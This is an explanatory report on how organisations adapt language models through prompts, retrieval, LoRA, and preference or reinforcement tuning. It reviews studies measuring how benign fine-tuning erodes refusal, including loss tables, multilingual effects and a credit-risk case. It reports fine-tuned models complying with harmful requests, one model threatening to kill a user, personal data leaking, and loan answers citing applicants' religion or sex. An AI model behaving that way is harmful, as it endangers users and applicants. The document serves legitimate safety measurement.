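# Adapting language models to a domain while preserving their safety behaviour

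## Default safety behaviour and the ways a model is adapted

A general-purpose language model does not know any one organisation's procedures, forms or private vocabulary. Hospitals, banks, law firms and public agencies therefore adapt such models by writing standing instructions, connecting the model to internal documents, or training it further on their own data. After further training, a model may carry out some dangerous requests that it refused at release, even if the training data contained nothing dangerous. Researchers described this effect in 2023, and others have since tried to measure, explain and prevent it.

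In this report, the modifier is the organisation that adapts a model supplied by someone else. The starting model is the version that the developer trained for safety and released. The adapted model is what the modifier produces from it, which may have new weights or may be the old weights inside a new system. Safety drift is any change in safety behaviour between the starting model and the adapted model, for better or worse.

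### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. The model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The resulting pretrained model is awkward to use. Given a nurse's question about a drip rate, it may produce five more questions about drip rates, because exam papers and forum pages contain similar lists of questions. It also continues a request for help with a poisoning as it would any other text.

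In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the most common techniques for turning a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers can include safety data in both, using harmful requests paired with refusals for instruction tuning and comparisons in which raters preferred the careful reply for RLHF. Meta used this approach to build the safeguards in Llama-2-Chat, one of the two models that Qi and colleagues studied.

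Post-training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set and adds no separate safety component. It mainly changes how the model responds when someone asks about a subject such as poisons, and does not reliably delete what the model learned about it. The released assistant is itself a product of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, as Anthropic points out about its model Claude. A customer who fine-tunes an assistant adds a late round to a training process that someone else designed, usually without access to the data from the earlier rounds.

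### What default safety behaviour includes

Default safety behaviour is how a model responds to harmful or risky requests when its developer releases it, before any customer changes it. Its most visible part is refusal. To measure refusal, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests, and the share it declines is its refusal rate. Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the model should decline under the safety policy. The lists often contain hundreds of requests or more, so researchers usually use a judge, a model or classifier that labels each answer as safe or unsafe, or as refusal or compliance.

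Refusing is only one way to answer an unsafe request safely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) contrast the traditional view that refusal is the only correct response with a newer view that also accepts safe partial answers. These answers explain the possible harm and point to useful resources, but stay general and leave out details that somebody could act on directly. For example, a model asked how many tablets of a common painkiller would be fatal could simply refuse, or it could explain that an overdose can destroy the liver and that treatment works best early, and say where to call for help. A judge that looks for refusals may count the second reply as compliance, while one that looks for harm would probably rate it safe.

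A hospital pharmacist may need a drug's toxic dose as a plain number. Declining a legitimate request like this because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. The XSTest test set checks for it with 250 safe prompts worded to look unsafe. A higher refusal rate therefore does not prove that a model is better, and a shift towards caution can also be a fault.

Lists of harmful questions capture two other parts of default behaviour less well: protection of personal data and caution with tools. A released assistant will typically decline to piece together a private person's address and daily movements, and it should use a medical record only for the task at hand. A careful assistant asked to clear up duplicate appointments in a calendar shows what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. Developers train for both behaviours to differing degrees. Both are harder to score than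 an answer to a question about explosives, because the right conduct depends heavily on who is asking and what permissions they hold.

Providers also put filters around their models. Microsoft (2026), for instance, introduced a setup wizard that recommends controls such as filters for personal information and protection against attempts to get a model to break its rules. Such filters are separate software, so further training does not change them. However, a modifier that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers loses the provider's filters and has only the behaviour in the weights and any controls it builds itself.

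### Instructions in the prompt

Suppose a hospital group wants an assistant adapted to its clinical protocols and vocabulary. Its staff say "amber call" when a patient is getting worse and a doctor must see them within thirty minutes. No general model's training data uses the phrase in that sense.

The simplest remedy is a system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before every user's message. The hospital writes a page or two explaining who the users are, what an amber call is, which protocol numbers to quote, and when to send the nurse to a human. This changes only the model's input and leaves the weights as the developer released them, so deleting the prompt completely undoes the adaptation. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and move on to training only if they need better performance or keep seeing the same errors.

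Space used to be the obvious limit on this method, but it hardly limits the newest models. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on its cloud platform in November 2026, has a combined limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That is enough for a large collection of protocols. But the model has to process all the pasted text with every question, which costs money and takes time, and somebody has to keep the text up to date.

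### Retrieval

Retrieval deals with both problems by finding relevant documents when a request arrives and placing only those in the model's input. The hospital's software splits the protocols into passages and indexes them, commonly by converting each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a nurse asks about an amber call for a patient on a blood thinner, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and inserts them above the question before the model answers.

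Retrieval draws on a document collection and, again, changes the model's input. It works well for facts that change and facts that someone must be able to check. If the pharmacy revises a dose on Monday and the index picks up the revision, that day's answers can use the new dose and cite the page. The search can also enforce permissions, so that a porter's question never retrieves a psychiatric note. Retrieval does little for the model's style or skill, and it fails when the search misses the relevant document. For example, a nurse who types "amber call" may not find a protocol that uses only the phrase "urgent medical review". The retrieved text can also influence which requests the model declines, so safety behaviour may change even though the weights do not.

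### Continued pretraining on documents

The hospital could instead train the model directly on its documents, such as protocols, guidelines and perhaps years of discharge letters. This method, called continued pretraining, uses the same procedure as the original pretraining. The model predicts each next token in the raw text, and training adjusts its weights based on how the prediction compares with the actual token. Afterwards, the model can interpret "amber call" and many local abbreviations in context. Continued pretraining suits fields whose vocabulary is rare in general text, but it needs far more material than a prompt does.

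Training on documents is a poor way to store exact facts, because nothing ensures that the model will reproduce a dose correctly. Documents also contain few questions with answers, so a modifier who trains on them usually has to teach the model to answer questions afterwards. If the documents include personal data, such as a letter, the model may reproduce fragments of it for any user, because its weights have no per-user access controls. Among commercial services, this method seems to be less common than training on examples. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces Customization for Amazon Nova Models with Ready-to-Use SageMaker Recipes* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers it for its own Nova models.

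### Supervised fine-tuning on question–answer pairs

Most projects that train a model begin with supervised fine-tuning. The hospital's clinicians write examples, each containing the standing instructions, a request, and the answer they would want. Microsoft suggests 50 to 100 good examples for a first test and 500 or more for production. Google Cloud mentions hundreds to thousands, and recommends the method for strict output formats, classification, extracting particular items from text, and matching a field's style or tone. The hospital might use it to produce handover notes that always follow the house template.

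Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation. With s for the instructions, u for the request, a for the answer, θ for the starting weights and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The sum runs over all the examples. Each term is zero if the model gives the clinicians' answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token contributes its own penalty. If the clinicians wrote "amber" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1.

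Nothing in the sum rewards keeping old behaviour. Suppose the starting model declines a certain dangerous request 99 times in 100, and the hospital's 600 examples contain nothing like it, as one would expect. Two possible updates could fit those examples equally well even if the model still declined 99 times in 100 after one but only 60 times after the other. The sum would be the same for both. It does not reward refusing less often, either. Whether refusal suffers depends on how far the weight changes that produce good handover notes also affect the model's handling of dangerous requests. In the plain version of the method, the adapted model stays near its starting point only because training begins there and takes a limited number of small steps.

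Before running any experiments, Qi and colleagues argued that fine-tuning always changes a model, usually by specialising it in a useful way, and that there is no reason to assume the change leaves its safety training intact. Whoever fine-tunes the model may have little control over how it changes. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, the only setting they could control was the number of epochs (passes through the data).

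### LoRA

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most people who adapt one avoid it and usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model computes with W + BA.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary size in a mid-sized model, holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original matrix. At rank 64 the share is 3.1%. Modifiers can attach adapters to all the large matrices or only to some. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the task.

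Although the percentage is small, BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter all 16.8 million entries. The low rank restricts the pattern of these changes but not their size. The objective is also unchanged, so LoRA by itself adds no term that protects refusals. LoRA does make safety drift easier to check. As long as the modifier stores the adapter separately, switching the adapter off restores the starting model exactly, and a tester can put the same questions to both versions.

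### Preference and reinforcement training

Preference tuning is useful for qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down. The hospital supplies pairs of answers to the same question and marks the one its senior nurses preferred, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Microsoft offers a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model, and recommends it for subjective qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and style. Unlike plain supervised fine-tuning, the standard DPO formula measures both probabilities relative to the starting model's. This helps keep the tuned model close to the starting model, but the comparison covers only the requests in the training set.

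Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. In Google Cloud's version, the model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, up to 16 weighted reward functions score them from −1 to 1, and the service updates a LoRA adapter to raise the score. A reward function can be a comparison with a known answer, a small program, or another model that applies a marking scheme. A few dozen to a few hundred prompts may be enough. The method suits work with a checkable result, such as assigning the right billing codes to an operation note, but is a bad fit for teaching bedside manner.

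In both methods the modifier can train for safety, either by including pairs of answers in which the better one is a refusal or by using a reward function that penalises disclosing a patient's details. The training then rewards safe conduct, at least on requests like those included. But someone has to think of doing this, and the billing department is unlikely to have planned for it.

Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) extends reinforcement training to whole workflows. A customer brings its documents, conventions and terminology into a managed environment, where the model trains with simulated tools. Only people allowed to see the underlying data can use the resulting model. This is one way to protect restricted data, since a model can't lock what it learned from particular documents away from some of its users. The service was in private preview in June 2026.

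### Tools and stored memory

So far, the hospital's assistant can only hold conversations. The hospital turns it into an agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, so that it can find a bed, draft a prescription for signature or page the doctor on an amber call. The system's developer describes each tool in the model's input. To call a tool, the model produces a structured request, and ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the input for the next step.

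Memory lets the agent keep information from one step or one day to the next. Microsoft's agent service has three kinds of memory. Session memory keeps track of a single conversation, user memory stores facts and preferences across conversations, such as a user's dairy allergy, and procedural memory records how to do a job, based on earlier runs. In Microsoft's early results on an agent benchmark, procedural memory raised success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points.

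The model's weights don't change, but the adapted system differs from the starting model in ways that matter for safety. The system can now act on a wrong answer. If it has memory, it also keeps changing after its approval, so it may handle the same request differently in March than it did in January, even without retraining.

An assistant can use any combination of these routes. The hospital might plausibly use a system prompt for rules, retrieval for the protocols, a small adapter for the handover template, and three or four tools. If the assistant answers something it should have declined, the cause may be any of these parts or their interaction.

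### Which routes organisations use

Most organisations seem not to change the model's weights. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in real use or in pilots. Fourteen relied on off-the-shelf models without tuning, five used supervised fine-tuning and one used reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 20 ran on closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Practitioners preferred prompting because it takes fewer examples and holds up better when the model is upgraded. Teams that chose open models did so because of cost or rules against sharing sensitive data, and a hospital could easily face both.

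In *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a 2025–2026 survey by the data practitioners' community DataTalks.Club, 76% of respondents said they used simple prompts, 71% retrieval, 35% tool calling and 29% fine-tuning. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

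None of these samples is representative. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, finished in November 2025, and warn against reading their results as fixed rates. DataTalks.Club does not publish its number of respondents. Still, the share changing model weights is around three in ten in both sources, which makes fine-tuning a minority practice but one too common to ignore.

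### Which fine-tuning services remain

In January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers a way to fine-tune their models or had announced one, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). By late 2026, their approaches to customer fine-tuning had diverged.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and on 2 July to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions will happen on 14 January 2027. A hospital with a tuned GPT-4.1 will then have to rebuild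 its assistant on another model, and it will be able to infer little about the new model's safety from its old tests.

As of April 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its own interface, though it invited interested customers to ask. In July, customers could still fine-tune one older Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's Bedrock platform, as well as Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama 3 models (AWS, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*).

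Google and Microsoft are still adding fine-tuning services. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, the same month it released several models in the newer Gemini 4 family. In February, Microsoft announced extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*), and in May it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5 to approved customers on its Foundry platform. So a customer who can no longer fine-tune an OpenAI model through OpenAI may be able to do so through Microsoft.

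The supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is growing too. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models...* (2026) announced support for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen models. A month later, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced 12 more, with supervised, preference and reinforcement training. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes tuning open models such as Llama 3.1, by LoRA or in full. A new project in December 2026 will therefore most likely fine-tune either an open-weight model or one of the limited number of closed models on the big cloud platforms. Many of the open models are small. The 12 that AWS added to SageMaker range from about 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters.

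### What gets measured

Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the normal practice for adapting a model to a task, which is to try several settings, such as the LoRA rank and the number of epochs, and keep whichever performs best on held-back examples of the task. In their experiments the last epoch generally gave the highest accuracy, so they expect practitioners to deploy that version. Because this process selects for task performance, safety behaviour can improve or worsen along the way, and nobody will notice unless they test for it.

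At the hospital, the test set would consist of protocol questions and handover notes. It would not include requests for help with poisoning someone, because nurses do not ask the assistant for that. Qi and colleagues give a similar example, a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the starting model's safety training and take no precautions themselves. If fine-tuning has weakened that training without the makers noticing, students may be the first to find out.

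Surveys suggest that many teams test their systems informally or not at all. In the DataTalks.Club survey, 31% of respondents did not evaluate their systems' outputs, 38% did so by hand and 17% had automated tests. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they studied worked without formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. These figures do not separate safety tests from quality tests, so it is unknown what share of modifiers compare a model's refusals before and after adaptation.

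## How much refusal is lost in controlled fine-tuning experiments

Researchers measure how fine-tuning affects refusal by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after training and comparing its answers. Qi and colleagues did this in October 2023, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets. Later experiments mostly use the same method with newer models, more kinds of training data and larger sets of test requests.

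### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited, including malware, fraud and invasion of privacy. GPT-4 used the policy, the request and a marking scheme to score each answer from 1, for declining or steering away, to 5, for doing everything the user asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. It excludes answers that hedge or stay general, so the share of requests a model fails to refuse can be higher than the harmfulness rate.

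The text-only training data came from two public collections of everyday requests with answers. An older OpenAI model generated the roughly 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 in Dolly. The researchers first removed examples that seemed to touch on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a customer who had not thought about safety. The remaining examples probably contained very few refusals.

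After one epoch on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on 330 requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Training Llama on harmless conversations about images raised its rate from zero to 18.8%.

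In all of these cases, refusal fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, perhaps because the developers' safety data had covered some subjects better than others.

The experiments showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in a closed model as well as an open one, even when the person fine-tuning the model follows the recommended recipe. They covered only two models and three datasets, so they could not show how much the loss depends on the model and the training data. Both models are now obsolete, and the 31.8% figure does not predict the result for a model released in 2026.

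### Different data, different losses

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift. The researchers used it to fine-tune four open models on up to five kinds of data, always using LoRA at rank 16 for one epoch. They then measured each model's refusal rate on seven public sets of harmful requests, about 4,000 requests in all, and averaged the seven rates. The table gives the average before training and the change afterwards in percentage points.

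| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

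Refusal fell in 15 of the 16 combinations and didn't change in the other, Gemma-3-4B with mathematics. Training on mathematics lowered refusal by at most 5.6 points, and training on general instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. The effect of code varied widely by model. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate barely changed, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 78.1% of the requests to 13.6% after the same training with the same settings. Seth and colleagues conclude that a modifier should measure drift in each model it deploys rather than infer it from the subject of the training data.

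Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences within the mathematics column could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 64-point gap between two models trained on code.

Training on mathematics may not always cause such small losses, either. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for protecting refusal during training, includes an ordinary LoRA run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that SafeTune also uses. It reports "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the latter lost only 2.8 points in the table. The two experiments tested safety in different ways and may have trained at different strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a team about to train on harmless maths problems can't assume its losses will be as small as those in SafeTune.

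In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned several open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support, which are closer to what companies train on than public datasets are. They tested the models with SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests. On average, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests before fine-tuning and less than 10% afterwards, and their answers shifted towards harmful compliance.

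Choudhari and Singh also varied the training messages. One version kept the customers' personal data, another removed it, and a third kept it but swapped the roles of the two speakers. Refusal fell most when the personal data stayed in. Models trained that way also leaked personal data within their harmful answers, at rates above 10%. When the researchers asked philosophical questions unrelated to travel, the models often steered the conversation back to bookings, and those trained on personal data sometimes gave out identifying details. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

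They advise removing personal data from training sets as a safety measure, on top of any legal duty to do so. That seems sound, and it takes little effort compared with the alternatives. But it would not have prevented the loss of refusal in these models, because training on booking messages weakened refusal even without the personal data.

### The language of training and testing

All the training data so far was in English or came from a single source. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) kept the content the same and changed the language. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six small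 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language, three times with different random seeds. Including variations in the settings, they compared 357 models.

For the test they used the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, in English and in translations that native speakers had corrected. Their measure is the rate of harmful compliance, so here a higher number is worse. These are the results for the smallest model in each family when the test was in English:

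| Starting model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Harmful compliance more than doubled in Gemma-3-1B after fine-tuning in any of the three languages. Llama-3.2-1B barely changed after English but got clearly worse after the other two. Qwen3-0.6B had little refusal to lose and seemed to improve, especially after Hindi. When tested in Hindi, its harmful compliance fell from 42.3% to 4.8%. But it also began to fail on harmless requests. A model that can't answer much of anything will comply with few harmful requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged Qwen3-0.6B.

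The most awkward result for anyone who tests only in English came from a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. English training hardly moved it, and training in other languages generally made it more cautious in English. After one epoch of Portuguese, however, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A hospital in Porto that adapted this model in Portuguese and ran an English safety test could well have concluded that the model had become safer. (Compliance in languages other than English usually started from a lower base, so a fourfold rise is smaller in percentage points than it sounds.)

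When Hawkins and colleagues tested each model in its training language, the smallest Gemma and Llama models showed larger relative increases in languages with more text online, even though developers have less safety data for rarer languages. The bigger models showed no statistically significant link between the amount of online text and the size of the increase. The Irish results are the least reliable, because reviewers found 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, against 2% or less for the other languages.

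General ability did not reliably predict harmful compliance either. Hawkins and colleagues ran a short version of a standard knowledge test on every model, and higher scores went with more harmful compliance in some models and less in others. So the fact that a fine-tuned model still does its job well doesn't show whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

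Whoever fine-tunes the model also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged over for each update. With 50,000 examples, one epoch takes about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and about 3,100 at a batch size of 16.

Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size while training Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same harmless Alpaca data. With the recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128, the harmfulness rate reached the 16.1% given above. Reducing the batch size to 16 raised it to 23.6%, and also increasing the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised it to 46.4%. They suggest that larger and less stable changes push the model further from its safety training.

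In the same experiments, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, at 25.2% against 16.1%. But the LoRA run used batches of 16, and full fine-tuning with that batch size gave 23.6%, so batch size may account for most of the gap. The learning rates also differed. The comparison therefore can't show that LoRA is more dangerous, but it is evidence against the idea that LoRA protects refusals because it trains so few parameters.

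LoRA has a strength setting, a fixed factor by which the training software multiplies the product BA before adding it to the original weights. Hawkins and colleagues used a fairly high factor of 8 in their main experiments and repeated some of them with a factor of 2, the same as in SafeTune. With English data, Gemma-3-1B's harmful compliance rose from 30.2% to 44.1% at the lower factor, compared with 65.5% at the higher one. With Portuguese data it rose to 36.8% instead of 72.0%. The researchers describe the drift as significant in all the models even at the lower factor. That is hard to accept for Llama-3.2-1B trained in English, since its rate went from 34.5% to 35.0%. Lowering the factor also didn't always help. The Hindi-trained Gemma, tested in Hindi, complied with 43.3% of the requests at the lower factor and 42.0% at the higher one.

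Harmfulness rates were lower after five epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca than after one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, while Llama's was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse at everything else, including giving harmful answers. The multilingual experiments support this explanation. Going from one epoch to three seldom made much difference in English, and after five the compliance rate often dropped to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. Most of the loss of refusal happened in the first epoch, so stopping after one full epoch gives little protection.

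### Larger and closed models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Such models are cheap to train hundreds of times, and many organisations use them, but they are far smaller than the best models available.

Within the range of sizes tested, model family and fine-tuning data seem to affect how much refusal is lost at least as much as size does. The multilingual experiments give some sign that larger models keep their refusals better, since those of 3 to 4 billion parameters generally changed less than those of about 1 billion. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, using the gentler LoRA setting. Harmful compliance rose in the Llama when they tested it in English and fell in the Qwens, much as it had in the smaller versions. However, English data did more harm than Hindi to the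 8-billion Llama, the reverse of the result for the 1-billion one. In SafeTune, the largest of the four models lost more refusal on general instructions than either of the 4-billion ones.

There is less evidence on closed models. After the GPT-3.5 experiments, the closest thing to a test of a modern commercial model is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, in which Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly. It answered fewer harmful requests than the open models they tested, but its answers could be nastier than before fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, it produced a threat to kill the user for voting in an election and a crude sexual insult. The researchers saw nothing similar from the original model.

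GPT-4o-mini is small for a commercial model, and none of these experiments includes newer tunable models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5. Those models may have had more thorough safety training, and the cloud platforms may add their own protections during tuning, so their losses could be smaller. The open-model results give customers good reason to check for lost refusals after tuning, but they don't predict how large the loss will be.

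### Chance, disagreement and what refusal leaves out

Comparing a model before and after training is a strong way to show that training changed it, but a weaker way to measure the size of the change, because results vary so much from run to run. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three speech models on random portions of a set of harmless spoken questions. One of them, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the test requests before training, 5.4% after training on a quarter of the data, 2.9% after half and 32.7% after three quarters. Someone who had tested Kimi-Audio only with half the data could have concluded that training reduced harmful answers. Across all three models and two sets of test requests, harmful answers rose in 15 of 18 such comparisons and fell in three.

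Repeated training runs help separate the effect of fine-tuning from chance. Hawkins and colleagues averaged three runs for each setting, and Fraser and colleagues trained five models in much the same way to see how far their harmfulness scores spread through chance alone. SafeTune's table rests on one random seed and on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so an identical rerun would reproduce the numbers without showing how much they would vary with a different seed.

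Refusal rates also vary by test set. Seth and colleagues found that their medically trained Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because they looked for stock opening phrases of a refusal on AdvBench but used a trained classifier on HarmBench. A modifier who ran only HarmBench would have thought the model's refusal behaviour was nearly intact. Averaging over seven test sets makes the result depend less on any one of them.

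In SafeTune, Gemma-3-4B lost 26.4 points of refusal after training on Dolly, but in the multilingual experiments its refusal rate barely changed after training on 1,000 English examples modelled on Dolly. The examples, LoRA settings and test requests all differed, and neither team set out to separate their effects. A result from one dataset and training recipe may therefore not hold even for similar ones.

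Refusal rates count a useless answer to a question about explosives much like a useful one, and they don't measure whether the person asking could have found the same information in a library. Qi and colleagues partly addressed this by counting only answers that fully served the request, and they concede that judging how realistic or serious the harm would be takes experts in each field. Most of the requests are also blunt, single questions. Seth and colleagues did not test attempts to wear down a model's refusals over several turns, or instructions hidden in a document.

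Some damage may not show up in refusals. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that could no longer judge what personal information is appropriate to share in a given setting after training on seemingly harmless data, such as examples of proactive helpfulness or code that prints its internal variables for debugging. This happened independently of the models' other safety behaviour. A hospital's assistant might refuse every request on all seven of SafeTune's lists and still tell a porter why a patient was admitted.

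## Safety changes in medical, legal and financial models

The experiments so far mostly tested whether a model refuses requests that would be wrong in almost any setting, such as help with malware or fraud. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this general safety and measures it separately from domain safety, which concerns dangers specific to the model's field. A hospital assistant fails on general safety if it writes a phishing email, and on domain safety if it gives an adult's dose for a child. A lending assistant that uses an applicant's religion to justify rejecting them also fails on domain safety.

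Failures in medical, legal and financial models can look like ordinary work. Nurses are supposed to ask about doses and loan officers to ask for reasons, so the right response is often a correct and lawful answer instead of a refusal. A model can therefore keep refusing requests about explosives while getting worse at the decisions its users bring to it every day. It can also improve at those decisions while becoming more willing to answer dangerous requests.

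### A credit-risk assistant

Seth and colleagues measured both general and domain safety in an assistant for judging credit risk, which they trained on 1,035 loan decisions. They tested general safety with ordinary harmful requests. For domain safety, they used adversarial prompts about fair lending and recorded how often the model refused and how often it cited a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision. They then repaired the model's weights and added steering, which edits the model's internal activations while it answers.

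| Stage | General refusal | Fair-lending refusal | Answers citing protected attributes | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After training | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The share of fair-lending answers that cited a protected attribute rose from two thirds to nearly all. A bank that ran only the general test would have missed this. It would have seen the refusal rate fall by four points, and might well have accepted that in exchange for better loan decisions, since the quality score rose by more than half.

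Seth and colleagues describe a collapse to zero refusals on the fair-lending prompts, but the rate fell from only 8.3%, so the starting model already did poorly. Every percentage in the two fair-lending columns is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test had 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, and answers citing protected attributes rose from 16 to 23, which is harder to dismiss. Because the prompts were adversarial, neither rate measures how often ordinary loan applications would draw such answers.

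It is less clear why the training had this effect. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on past decisions learns to always give a decision and a reason, and when a prompt mentions the applicant's religion, the model can use that as the reason.

The repair worked much better for general safety than for fair lending. Fixing the weights raised general refusal above its original level, but 91.7% of the fair-lending answers still cited a protected attribute. Seth and colleagues then tried steering the model's later layers, where they had found most of the damage. Strong steering there made the model much less useful, so they settled on a gentler change to earlier layers. They report that this closed the remaining gap, and fair-lending refusals did return to 8.3%, but the final model still cited protected attributes more often than the starting model had (83.3% against 66.7%). They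 also filtered the outputs but did not report the filter's effect separately.

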